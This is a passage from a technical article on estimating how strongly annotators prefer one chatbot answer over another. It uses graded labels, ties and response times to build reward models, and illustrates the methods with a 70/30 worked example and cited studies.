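A developer can also estimate personal cut-points from all of an annotator's labels, which removes the effect of habits such as avoiding the top grade. However, multiplying one person's utilities, cut-points and noise by six leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so comparing people's utilities requires a further assumption. With shared cut-points, the developer assumes that "much better" covers the same range of utility gaps for everyone. With personal cut-points, the developer must instead assume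 that everyone's choices are equally noisy, as with choice frequencies. Personal cut-points also need plenty of data, and the published HelpSteer3 comparisons average only about 20 to 30 labels per annotator, from which a developer would have to estimate up to five cut-points for each person.

Wang and colleagues measured the reliability of the labels in HelpSteer2-Preference with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. The raw labels scored only 0.489. The final dataset scored 0.878, but most of the improvement came from filtering. For each comparison, the researchers kept the three most similar labels and dropped the comparison if these still differed by more than two points. They also dropped comparisons whose average rounded to zero.

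In the 70/30 conflict, this procedure removes the minority's influence almost entirely. A panel of three random annotators is unanimous for A 34.3% of the time and for B 2.7% of the time. Every other panel contains both a +1 and a −3, which are four points apart, so the filter drops it. A wins 93% of the remaining comparisons. Even the weighted loss, which put B ahead by 0.25 on the unfiltered labels, now puts A ahead by 1.44, because 0.343 × 1 is more than 0.027 × 3. Panels of four or five also favour A.

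The spread rule removed about 10% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons, compared with 63% of three-person panels in this example, so conflicts this sharp were probably uncommon in HelpSteer2. Filtering makes sense if disagreement comes from careless labelling, but if people disagree because they want different things, a developer needs the removed labels.

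## What does it mean when an annotator calls two answers equal?

Unlike NVIDIA's interface, Chatbot Arena's has a tie button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed nearly 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose a tie in 18.7% of them and rated both answers as bad in another 17.0%. Ties are evidence about intensity, because someone who barely prefers A will often call A and B equal, while someone with a lot at stake rarely will.

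Suppose seventy annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility and thirty prefer answer B by 6. Suppose also that nobody errs and that everyone reports a tie when their utilities for the two answers differ by less than a threshold τ. If τ is between 1 and 6, the seventy report ties and B wins every decisive vote, so only the strong preferences count. If τ is below 1, nobody reports a tie and A wins by 70 to 30. Allowing ties can also give strong preferences too much influence. With τ between 1 and 6, one person who prefers B by 6 would outvote ninety-nine who prefer A by 1, even though A has the higher total utility.

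### Two models of a tie

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. A person perceives the utility difference Δ with logistic noise, picks A if the perceived difference is above τ, picks B if it is below −τ, and otherwise reports a tie:

P(A) = σ(Δ − τ)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − τ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

The Rao-Kupper model of ties is ordinal regression with two cut-points. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge may not be able to detect a small difference, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when τ, the threshold for ties, is 0. When τ is 1, two answers of equal utility tie 46% of the time.

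Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted the odds of A over B to stay at e^Δ, as in the Bradley-Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Together these requirements give

P(A) : P(B) : P(tie) = e^(Δ/2) : e^(−Δ/2) : 2ν

where ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1, equal answers tie half the time.

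Discarding ties has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson's, one person's remaining picks follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the developer has less data but can still estimate the gap correctly. Under Rao and Kupper's, fitting Bradley-Terry to the remaining picks overestimates the gap by up to τ. At τ = 1, a Δ of 1 is estimated as 1.43. The models also differ in how often strong preferences produce ties. If equal answers tie half the time, someone with Δ = 6 still reports a tie 9% of the time under Davidson's model, but only 0.7% of the time under Rao and Kupper's.

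### The same conflict at different thresholds

With Rao and Kupper's noise, the 70/30 population votes as follows:

| τ | A wins | B wins | Ties | Pull of a minority member relative to a majority member | Largest majority for A that B can still beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0% | 2.15 | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.6% | 42.6% | 13.7% | 2.26 | 69.3% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 38.1% | 26.8% | 2.61 | 72.3% |
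| 2 | 18.8% | 32.8% | 48.4% | 4.43 | 81.6% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 29.8% | 61.8% | 9.41 | 90.4% |

A person's pull is their chance of picking their favourite minus their chance of picking the other answer. B leads once τ exceeds about 0.65. At τ = 1, a majority member reports a tie 38% of the time and a minority member 0.6% of the time, so nearly all the votes lost to ties are from people with mild preferences.

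A utilitarian wants a ratio of 6 in the fifth column and 85.7% in the last. The ratio reaches 6 at a τ of about 2.4 and keeps rising, so at τ = 3 a minority of 10% would win even though the other answer has the larger sum. A tie button therefore helps only if its threshold suits the intensities in the population, which the developer was trying to find out. The developer has some influence over the threshold through the instructions. Telling annotators to report a tie only when they see no difference presumably leads to a lower τ than inviting them to report one whenever either answer would be fine.

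Davidson's model gives B a larger lead, 37.2% to 27.2% at ν = 1. If the developer splits the ties evenly, each person's expected score for A is exactly σ(Δ/2). The tie button then has the same effect as halving the choice precision β, which is enough to put B ahead.

### What the threshold reveals

If one person compares the same two answers many times, their win shares determine both unknowns in Rao and Kupper's model. Writing logit(p) for log(p/(1 − p)),

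Δ = ½ [logit P(A) − logit P(B)]

τ = −½ [logit P(A) + logit P(B)]

Someone who picks A 50% of the time and B 11.9% of the time has Δ = 1 and τ = 1. As with graded labels, both numbers are in units of that person's noise, but the noise cancels in the ratio Δ/τ, which measures a preference in multiples of the smallest difference the person bothers to report. That difference may not be worth the same to everyone.

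A pooled model can't recover the threshold this way. When fitted to the votes at τ = 1, it reproduces the three shares perfectly with a threshold of 0.55 and a lead for B of 0.07. The thirty almost never report a tie, which lowers the single threshold the model fits to everybody.

### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

A developer can discard ties, count each one as half a win for both answers, or fit a model that predicts them. Chatbot Arena counted them as half-wins, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). In the 70/30 population at τ = 1, discarding the ties gives B a lead of 0.09, and splitting them gives B a lead of 0.06. All three methods put the answer with more outright wins ahead, so the choice of method affects only the size of the lead.

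Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what splitting does to one person's measured preference. If the Rao-Kupper model is true, the Bradley-Terry gap fitted to the split votes is

Δ − log[(c + e^(−Δ)) / (1 + c·e^(−Δ))], with c = (e^τ + e^(−τ))/2

The fitted gap is always smaller than the true one, by at most log c, which is 0.43 at τ = 1. At that τ, a Δ of 1 shrinks by 20% to 0.80, while a Δ of 6 shrinks by only 7% to 5.57. Splitting the ties still helps the minority because strong preferences shrink proportionally less than mild ones.

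Liu, Ge and Zhu apply the same formula to datasets that never offered a tie, assuming that annotators who see no difference choose at random. This assumption is doubtful. In the threshold model, a majority member who reports a tie at τ = 1 still leans towards A 61% of the time. If annotators follow that lean when they have to choose, their picks fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so there is no bias to correct.

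Correcting for the supposed bias improved their results. On a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of a very small language model rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. Two language models then judged a larger model trained with the correction against one trained without it, and preferred the corrected model's answers in 54% to 56% of decisive comparisons. The researchers had no human ties for a further experiment, so they used ties labeled by the same two judges. One judge labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and the other labeled 3,553. Both rates are far below the Arena's, so it is unclear how closely these ties resemble human ones.

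Chen, Yang and colleagues generated 32 machine translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. They then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs as if they were ordinary picks made the translations worse. When they replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, adding tied pairs no longer reduced quality, and the trained models stayed closer to the reference model.

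Their measurements of reward gaps matter more for intensity. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs gave an average gap of 8.2 on new clear pairs and 0.7 on new tied pairs. But the standard deviation on tied pairs was 13.2, so many near-identical translations got large gaps in one direction or the other. With the Rao-Kupper version, trained on both kinds of pair, the standard deviation on tied pairs fell to 1.3 and the average gap on clear pairs was 2.9. Training without ties does little to teach a model that some gaps are small.

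Half-win labels can provide the same information without a threshold. Liu and colleagues used graded labels from 0 to 1, with a tie at 0.5, and varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 simulated labels. The larger of their two models scored 83.2% accuracy on RewardBench with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter and 82.4% with three quarters. The smaller model's accuracy also changed little and followed no clear pattern. But the prediction error, which depends on the size of the gaps as well as their direction, fell from 6.48 to 0.60 in the larger model when a quarter of the labels were ties. Predicting 50% for every pair would have scored 0.69, so the gaps learned without ties gave worse probabilities than a constant guess. Liu and colleagues argue that reward models don't need the Rao-Kupper model, since it adds a parameter to tune and nobody needs to forecast ties. Their argument is reasonable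 if half-win labels average out to the population's preferences, but it gives no reason to discard ties.

The treatment of ties also affects conclusions about language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that Arena votes between two versions of one model are more lopsided than Bradley-Terry scores predict. The multiplier on the log-odds is 1.37 if they drop ties, 1.21 if they use Davidson's model and 1.19 if they count ties as half wins.

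### Easy questions and near-copies

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a draw means that two language models are equally good. They used three sets of arena votes, with 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that can read images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. They ran four rating systems through each dataset in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates made the predictions 0.5% to 3.0% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen battles instead made almost no difference.

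They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings hardly affected how often draws occurred, except that draws were slightly less common in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

These results count against moving two language models' ratings closer together after a tie, but they are compatible with the threshold model of answers. If a strong and a weak language model both name the right capital city, their answers have nearly the same utility, so a tie is the correct label. A reward model scores answers rather than language models, so it can learn from the tie.

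Other Arena studies find more ties between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties are most common between models whose decisive votes split almost evenly. Bakshi and colleagues found draws in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Near-copies tie more often, and their decisive votes are more lopsided. Both would follow if people compare similar answers with less noise but keep the same threshold for calling a tie. In that case, a tie between near-copies is good evidence of a small gap, though a decisive vote doesn't reliably indicate a large one.

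### Both good, both bad or hard to compare

An annotator may press "tie" because both answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to questions about local life, with three people judging each question. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957 (when Malaya became independent) or 1963 (when Malaysia was formed). Accepting both answers doesn't imply indifference, since a person from Sabah, which joined Malaysia in 1963, could accept either and still care a great deal which one a chatbot gives.

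Ties can also come from merits that are hard to compare. A boy wavering between a pony and a bicycle might call them equal, and still call them equal if the pony came with a saddle. If the first tie meant that the gap in value was small, adding a saddle he clearly wanted should have broken it. A developer can test for this by slightly improving one of two tied answers and asking again. If the annotator still calls the two equal, but notices the improvement at once when comparing the improved answer with its original, the tie is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

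A vote of "both are bad" reflects how good the answers are. In the model that Chen, Zheng and Zhu use, a voter chooses it when the better answer falls below a personal standard, however much the two differ in quality. That standard seems to rise over time. For fixed pairs of language models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could track for at least a month. The share of ties stayed flat, while the share of decisive votes fell.

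Counting these verdicts as ties can therefore erase strong preferences. Suppose that in the 70/30 population at τ = 1, the thirty find B poor and A dangerous. A regains the lead once about one in ten of them rejects both answers. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, according to Wang and colleagues, annotators should choose "neither response is valid" only for pairs with egregious faults, and should state a preference whenever both answers could merely be improved. This limits the loss. But a bad answer and a catastrophic one may both have egregious faults, and the gap between them can be very large. Asking annotators which of two rejected answers is worse would preserve the direction of their preference.

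Annotators may also call two answers equal out of carelessness, since pressing the tie button is quicker than reading two long answers. If everyone in the 70/30 population pressed it at random a fifth of the time, A and B would lose the same proportion of their wins and B would stay ahead. But the pooled estimate of the threshold would rise from 0.55 to 0.88, so a high threshold can be a sign of carelessness rather than mild preferences. If only the thirty were careless, B would lose its lead once they pressed the button at random at the same rate of about one time in ten.

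## Can the time a person takes to choose reveal intensity?

Response time captures some of an annotator's hesitation in every comparison without extra work from the annotator, while a tie button captures it only when the annotator gives up on choosing. Response time can also vary when choices don't, because someone who picks B every time can still pick it quickly or slowly. To convert response times into preference strengths, a developer needs a model of how people reach a decision.

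### From evidence to a choice and a time

The usual one is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed in the 1970s to explain how people retrieve memories. Its simplest version has three stages:

- The person reads both answers and takes them in. This is the non-decision time.
- Evidence starts at 0 and begins to move. It drifts at a speed v, the utility difference between A and B, while random noise pushes it up and down. The noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time.
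- The person picks A when the evidence reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. The time from the start of the drift to this moment is the decision time. A cautious person has a high boundary a.

The model gives a formula for the choice and another for the average decision time:

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. (At v = 0 the mean time is a².) The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with 2a as the choice precision. The second follows from a short argument. Count a pick of A as +1 and a pick of B as −1. The evidence always ends at +a or −a, so its average final value is a times the mean choice. The noise averages out, so the same value must also equal v times the mean time. Therefore

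mean choice / mean time = v/a

and since the mean choice is 2P(A) − 1 = tanh(av), the formula for the mean time follows.

With a = 1, a Bradley-Terry gap Δ is twice the drift. In the 70/30 population, the seventy have a drift of 0.5 and the thirty a drift of 3.

| Δ | Drift v | Chance of picking the favourite | Mean decision time | Untimed choices that one timed choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
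| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 12 | 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 | 6,800 |

Drifts of 3 and 6 both make the choice almost certain, but the mean decision time at 6 is half that at 3. A developer who sees only the choices needs about 1,200 repetitions to tell the two drifts apart with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Recording response times as well reduces this to six repetitions, provided the developer knows the boundary and the non-decision time.

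The last column compares two quantities from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The information in an untimed choice is proportional to the variance of the choice, which falls quickly toward zero as preferences get stronger. The information in a timed choice is proportional to the mean decision time, which shrinks far more slowly. Timing therefore adds little for the seventy, whose choices already vary, and a great deal for the thirty.

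It also helps with a problem that choice frequencies can't solve, that of telling a strong preference from a careful annotator. An annotator with a drift of 3 and a boundary of 1/6 picks the favourite 73% of the time, and so does one with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1. But the first decides 36 times as fast. If L is the log-odds of a person's choices and R is their mean choice divided by their mean time, then

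v = √(LR/2) and a = √(L/(2R))

L is hard to measure for strong preferences, so a developer would have to estimate a from a person's close choices and assume that the person is equally cautious in their other choices.

This solves only part of the problem, because the model sets everyone's noise to one unit. As with graded labels, that is an assumption, and response times can't show whether a unit of drift represents the same strength of preference in two people.

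### Speed without a noise curve

The intensities inferred from choice frequencies depend heavily on the assumed noise curve, and the drift-diffusion model is another such assumption. Economists have asked how much response times reveal without assuming that model.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito studied the case without random error in 2017. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) describe that work as providing a test of whether a person's choices and response times fit a model in which time reveals intensity. Response times can reveal differences in intensity even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but Ana's gaps are 1 and 9, while Ben's are 9 and 1. If people decide faster when the gap is larger, Ana will choose more slowly between X and Y than between Y and Z, and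 Ben will do the reverse.

The assumption can also be tested. Each person's gap between X and Z is the sum of the other two gaps, so both people should choose fastest between X and Z. The times give an ordering of the gaps. With three options, that ordering shows only that, for Ana, Y lies closer to X than to Z. With a rich enough set of options, it determines the whole utility scale except for its unit and zero point, a result that Kaufmann and colleagues take from Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet (1955). The result closely resembles Debreu's theorem, with speed in place of choice frequency.

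In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer allowed for random error. According to Echenique and colleagues, the paper gives a condition under which noisy choices and times together reveal which of two options a person prefers. In a simple version of the argument, the person perceives some difference d between A and B on each occasion, which equals the true difference plus noise that averages zero. They pick A if d is positive and B if it is negative, and they answer faster the further d is from 0. The picks made within any time limit are therefore those where d was above some level c, for A, or below −c, for B. If A has more picks than B at every time limit, then large perceived advantages for A are always at least as common as equally large ones for B. The average of d must then favour A, and so must the true difference, whatever the shape of the noise.

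Choice frequencies alone don't show which option is better on average. Suppose someone perceives A as better by 1 on 60% of occasions and B as better by 4 on the rest. They pick A more often, but A's average advantage is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so B is better. Response times hint at this because all the fastest choices are for B, but they don't settle the question. If we know only that larger differences lead to faster choices, the 4 could just as well be 1.1, in which case the average would be +0.16 and A would be better.

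This approach gains robustness by giving up most of the cardinal information. As Echenique and colleagues point out, it mainly concerns the order of two options. Inferring the size of the difference between them requires a known link between that size and decision time, which the drift-diffusion model provides.

### Learning a reward from timed choices

In 2024, Li and colleagues brought the ratio v/a into machine learning, for a system that asks one person a series of questions and must find their favourite option within a fixed total time. One of their examples is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips all look the same, but a customer who dislikes a product skips it faster.

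The method assumes that utility is linear in an option's features. For each pair of options, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear regression to these ratios. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, including decision times reduced the number of wrong recommendations. But the method needs repeated answers to the same question, and people who remember their first answer would presumably give the second one faster.

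A developer with one answer per question can't simply use each answer's own ratio. A very quick pick makes the ratio enormous, and for someone with a drift of 3 the ratios of single choices average about 4. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by minimising

t·g²/2 − z·g

summed over all the data, where t is the time, z is the choice (+1 or −1) and g is the model's prediction for the ratio. If g were a single number, the best fit would be the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times, which is the ratio of the averages and correctly approaches 3. The method works for any theory of decision-making that predicts this ratio, including some in which evidence for each option accumulates separately. For linear utilities, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the number of observations.

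Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on data from an experiment that Amasino and colleagues published in 2019, in which people made choices about money at different dates. They trained a model on 100 choices from each subject and predicted 40 others. The model got 6% of them wrong on average, and it predicted better with response times than without. Including response times also made the subjects appear more patient. About 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. If the drift-diffusion model were exactly right, the figure would be nearer 80%, so the predicted spread was probably too wide.

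Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, aimed at the neural reward models that developers actually train. The obvious method is to estimate the average time t̂ for each comparison first and then choose the reward gap r that minimises

(Y − r·t̂)²

where Y is the choice. But any error in t̂ passes straight into r. If t̂ is 20% too high for someone with a drift of 3, the estimate is 2.5. Their alternative starts from a rough first estimate r₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and minimises

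(Y − (T − t̂)·r₀ − r·t̂)²

where T is the time the person actually took. Let e be the error in t̂, so that t̂ = t + e. On average, the new term corrects the estimate to

(r·t + e·r₀)/(t + e)

which differs from the true r by e(r₀ − r)/(t + e). The two errors multiply. With the same 20% error in the time and an r₀ that is 10% too low, the estimate is 2.95. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

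Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of an estimator that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimator, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. They confirmed this on simulated data. Their loss also gave lower errors than the alternatives on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that AI systems generated from written prompts. The prompts and images were real, but an existing reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and a drift-diffusion simulation generated the choices and response times. The experiments therefore show that the estimator works if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but they do not test whether people do. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so it does not handle data from unidentified annotators whose preferences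 differ.

### What else takes time

The most obvious difficulty is that the measured time includes reading. In the 70/30 population, suppose reading adds 1 to everyone's time, the same time an undecided person takes to decide, and the developer forgets to subtract it. The estimated drift falls from 0.5 to 0.24 for each of the seventy and from 3 to 0.75 for each of the thirty. Estimates of strong preferences shrink the most because people with strong preferences decide fastest. Someone in the minority now seems to care 3.1 times as much as someone in the majority, when the true figure is 6.

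B still has the higher total at that point, but not once the uncorrected reading time exceeds about 6.8 times what an undecided person takes to decide. If that person takes two seconds, the threshold is 13.5 seconds, or roughly fifty words of reading. With very long answers, the ratio approaches 2.15, the same as for untimed picks.

A developer would try to subtract reading time from the time taken to choose. Li and colleagues treat reading time as constant for each person, which is reasonable when people only glance at two snacks, and found that not knowing it made little difference in their simulations. Sawarni and colleagues show that their loss is only mildly sensitive to a wrong value, but they acknowledge that in language tasks reading time may depend on the text. An annotator may also skim one answer and study another of the same length, so adjusting for word count can't fully correct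 the problem.

Caution is harder to spot. Methods that rely on the ratio v/a make a person who is twice as cautious appear to care half as much, while choice frequencies make the same person appear to care twice as much. This matters for a utilitarian sum because people may well be more cautious when they have more at stake. If the thirty keep their drift of 3 but have a boundary more than 2.57 times as high as the seventy's, summing the ratios puts A ahead. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research on survey choices in which slow answers sometimes accompanied intense deliberation between highly valued options.

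Distraction has a similar effect. Suppose one of the thirty people would average 0.33 per comparison over ten comparisons, but a phone call during one of them adds 10. The mean rises to 1.33 and the estimated drift falls to 0.75. Fatigue, boredom, practice and pay also change people's speed. An annotator who rushes because the job pays per comparison looks like someone with strong opinions about everything. If annotators learned that fast answers carried more weight, they could also rush to increase their influence.

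The difficulty of the comparison may be the most serious problem, because measuring response times more accurately wouldn't remove it. The drift reflects how easily a person can tell which option is better, which depends on more than how much better it is. Response times therefore mislead in the same cases as choice frequencies. An annotator quickly rejects an obvious spelling error but can take minutes to choose between two drug doses, even though the dose matters more.

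### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank around the idea that times are comparable only under similar conditions. It makes no use of the number of seconds, only of which comparison took longer. The procedure is:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which speed should mean roughly the same thing, such as all those by one annotator.
2. Rank each group's comparisons from the fastest to the slowest.
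3. Put an artificial entry with a fixed score of 0, the anchor, at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model so that its predicted gaps (winner minus loser) make these rankings probable.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It fills the ranking from the top, and each remaining entry takes the next place with probability proportional to e^(its gap). Every comparison ranks above the anchor, whose gap is 0, so the loss also pushes every predicted gap above 0. This is how the reward model learns the direction of each preference. When a group has only one comparison, with predicted gap s, the probability that it ranks above the anchor is e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which gives the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can therefore mix timed and untimed data.

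Ana's record shows what the ranking adds. She picks Y over Z quickly and X over Y slowly. A Bradley-Terry model finds Ana's true gaps (9 for the first comparison, 1 for the second) and Ben's (1 and 9) equally good explanations, since both give her two picks a probability of σ(9) · σ(1) = 73%. Under Plackett-Luce, Ana's gaps give the observed ranking a probability of

e⁹/(e⁹ + e¹ + 1) × e¹/(e¹ + 1) = 73%

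while Ben's gaps give it 0.03%.

Grouping by annotator removes differences in personal speed, and a long phone call can at worst push one comparison to the bottom of a list. But grouping also removes differences in overall intensity between people, which a utilitarian needs. If the thirty care six times as much as the seventy about every comparison, their lists look just like everyone else's. The method can recover the relative strength of one person's preferences, but it can detect the thirty's stake in A and B only if this pair matters more to them than most of the other pairs they judge.

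Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson distance correlation to measure success. It takes random pairs of answers and correlates the absolute size of the true utility gap with that of the predicted one. A score of 1 means the predicted gaps are right up to a linear rescaling, and 0 means they contain no linear information about the true ones. Ben's utilities rank all three options in the same order as Ana's, but would score −0.32 as a prediction of hers across the three pairs. A model with all of Ana's preferences reversed would score 1, so the measure only makes sense alongside ordinary accuracy. It also requires true utilities, which no dataset of human comparisons contains.

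In simulations those utilities are known. Kaufmann and colleagues generated 50 comparisons at a time, gave five groups of them different speeds and averaged over 100 runs:

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
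| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's results with 61% to 83% of the data. When the researchers ranked comparisons from different speed groups together, the correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, which is worse than ignoring the times. The improvement was smallest with the drift-diffusion model, which has the best psychological support of the three. Single decision times in that model are very noisy, with a standard deviation more than half their mean at a drift of 3.

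### Real people and long answers

Outside simulations, most of the support for using response times comes from quick choices between simple things. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose faster between foods when their preference was stronger, and took longer over gambles when they were close to indifferent. Echenique and colleagues add a study of mobile advertising, in which a model that included response times gave systematically different estimates from a standard choice model. Together with the choices about money and dates, this is good evidence that speed reflects intensity when people can grasp the options in a moment, but comparing two chatbot answers can take minutes.

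Kaufmann and colleagues ran the relevant test on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. The dataset records how long each judgment took. The researchers grouped comparisons by annotator and by length of text, and ranked them two at a time, because shorter rankings had proved more robust to noise. They trained a reward model 30 times for each method, starting from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench:

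| Signal that ranked the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| Annotation time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Real response times did no better than random numbers, and both did worse than using no signal. The method's success with language data came from agreement, which shows how widely people share a preference rather than how much any of them cares. On new MultiPref comparisons, however, response times scored 72.4% and random numbers 72.2%, both slightly above Bradley-Terry's 70.9%. That gain must come from the ranking loss itself, since random numbers produced nearly all of it.

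The recorded times help explain the failure. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text, but only −0.08 with agreement. Controlling for length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. The recorded times also included rating the strength of the preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. The time spent writing a justification could easily obscure any difference in how long annotators took to pick an answer.

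MultiPref is therefore a weak test of whether decision times reveal intensity, though it is a fair test of the times that such a project records. The correlation with agreement is also weak evidence because times could track intensity well even when people disagree, as they would if the thirty chose B quickly and the seventy chose A slowly. A better check would compare each person's times with that person's own stated strength of preference, or with what they would pay for the better answer. The interface would also need to let annotators finish reading before asking them to choose, and stop timing when they choose.

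## Can response times recover the average of a mixed population?

Even with such an interface and clean decision times, a developer would struggle to estimate each person's drift, because labels in most preference datasets are anonymous and each annotator gives only a few. One label and one decision time give very little information about a person's drift. A utilitarian sum needs only the population's average utility difference, but anonymous choices alone don't identify that average.

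### Dividing the pool's choices by its times

For one person with a boundary of 1, the mean choice divided by the mean time gives the drift. The obvious next step is to do the same with the whole pool. In the 70/30 population, the seventy have a drift of 0.5 and the thirty have a drift of −3 (negative because they prefer B), so

mean choice = 0.7 × 0.462 − 0.3 × 0.995 = 0.025

mean time = 0.7 × 0.924 + 0.3 × 0.332 = 0.746

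The ratio is about +0.03, which favours A, while the true average drift is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.55.

The ratio goes wrong because it is an average of people's drifts weighted by the time they take. The seventy hesitate and the thirty answer quickly, so the seventy get 87% of the weight. The ratio also can't reverse the majority's choice. Times are always positive, so the ratio has the same sign as the mean choice, and A stays ahead even if the thirty care a thousand times as much. The loss function that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan proposed in 2025 has this ratio as its best fit, so it fails in the same way when people disagree.

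### Weighting each label by its own time

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average drift even if each person labels only one comparison. The method converts each label and its response time into a single number whose expected value is that person's drift, then averages these numbers over everybody.

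The number is the choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) multiplied by a weight w(t) that depends on the decision time t. In a drift-diffusion model with boundary a and drift v, a person's average choice is tanh(av). Their choice and decision time are independent, so slips take as long as other choices. The average of choice times weight is therefore tanh(av) times the average weight. For this to equal v, the average weight must be v/tanh(av).

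The other property concerns how the drift changes the distribution of times. If f₀(t) is the density of an undecided person's times, someone with drift v has the density cosh(av) · e^(−v²t/2) · f₀(t). Combining the two gives a condition that must hold for every v:

∫ w(t) · f₀(t) · e^(−v²t/2) dt = v / sinh(av)

The left side is a Laplace transform, and a function's Laplace transform determines the function. Only one smooth w therefore works, and Echenique and colleagues write it as a ratio of two infinite series. For quick answers it is close to a/t − 1/a. With a boundary of 1, it takes these values:

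| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the 70/30 population, the average weight is 1.08 for the majority and 3.01 for the minority. Multiplying these weights by the groups' mean choices of 0.462 and −0.995 gives 0.5 and −3, so the population average is −0.55, which is correct. Subtracting 1/a in the weight removes the overshoot that comes from averaging each label's ratio of choice to time.

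For a reward model that is linear in the answers' features, Echenique and colleagues treat each weighted label as a noisy measurement of a utility difference and fit an ordinary linear regression. The estimate converges to the average preference vector, even though every comparison comes from a different person. They conclude that response times reduce the distortion to 1, from at least L/ℓ with choices alone. This holds only if people decide as their model of decision-making assumes.

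The noise is tolerable. A single weighted label from the 70/30 population has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so a hundred labels would give the average with a standard error of about 0.25 if the developer knew the boundary. Accidental clicks are more worrying. A label gets a weight of 49 when someone clicks by accident after a fiftieth of the time an undecided person needs. If that click is for A, it raises the average of a hundred labels by almost 0.5, which nearly cancels B's lead.

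### Finding the boundary from the fastest answers

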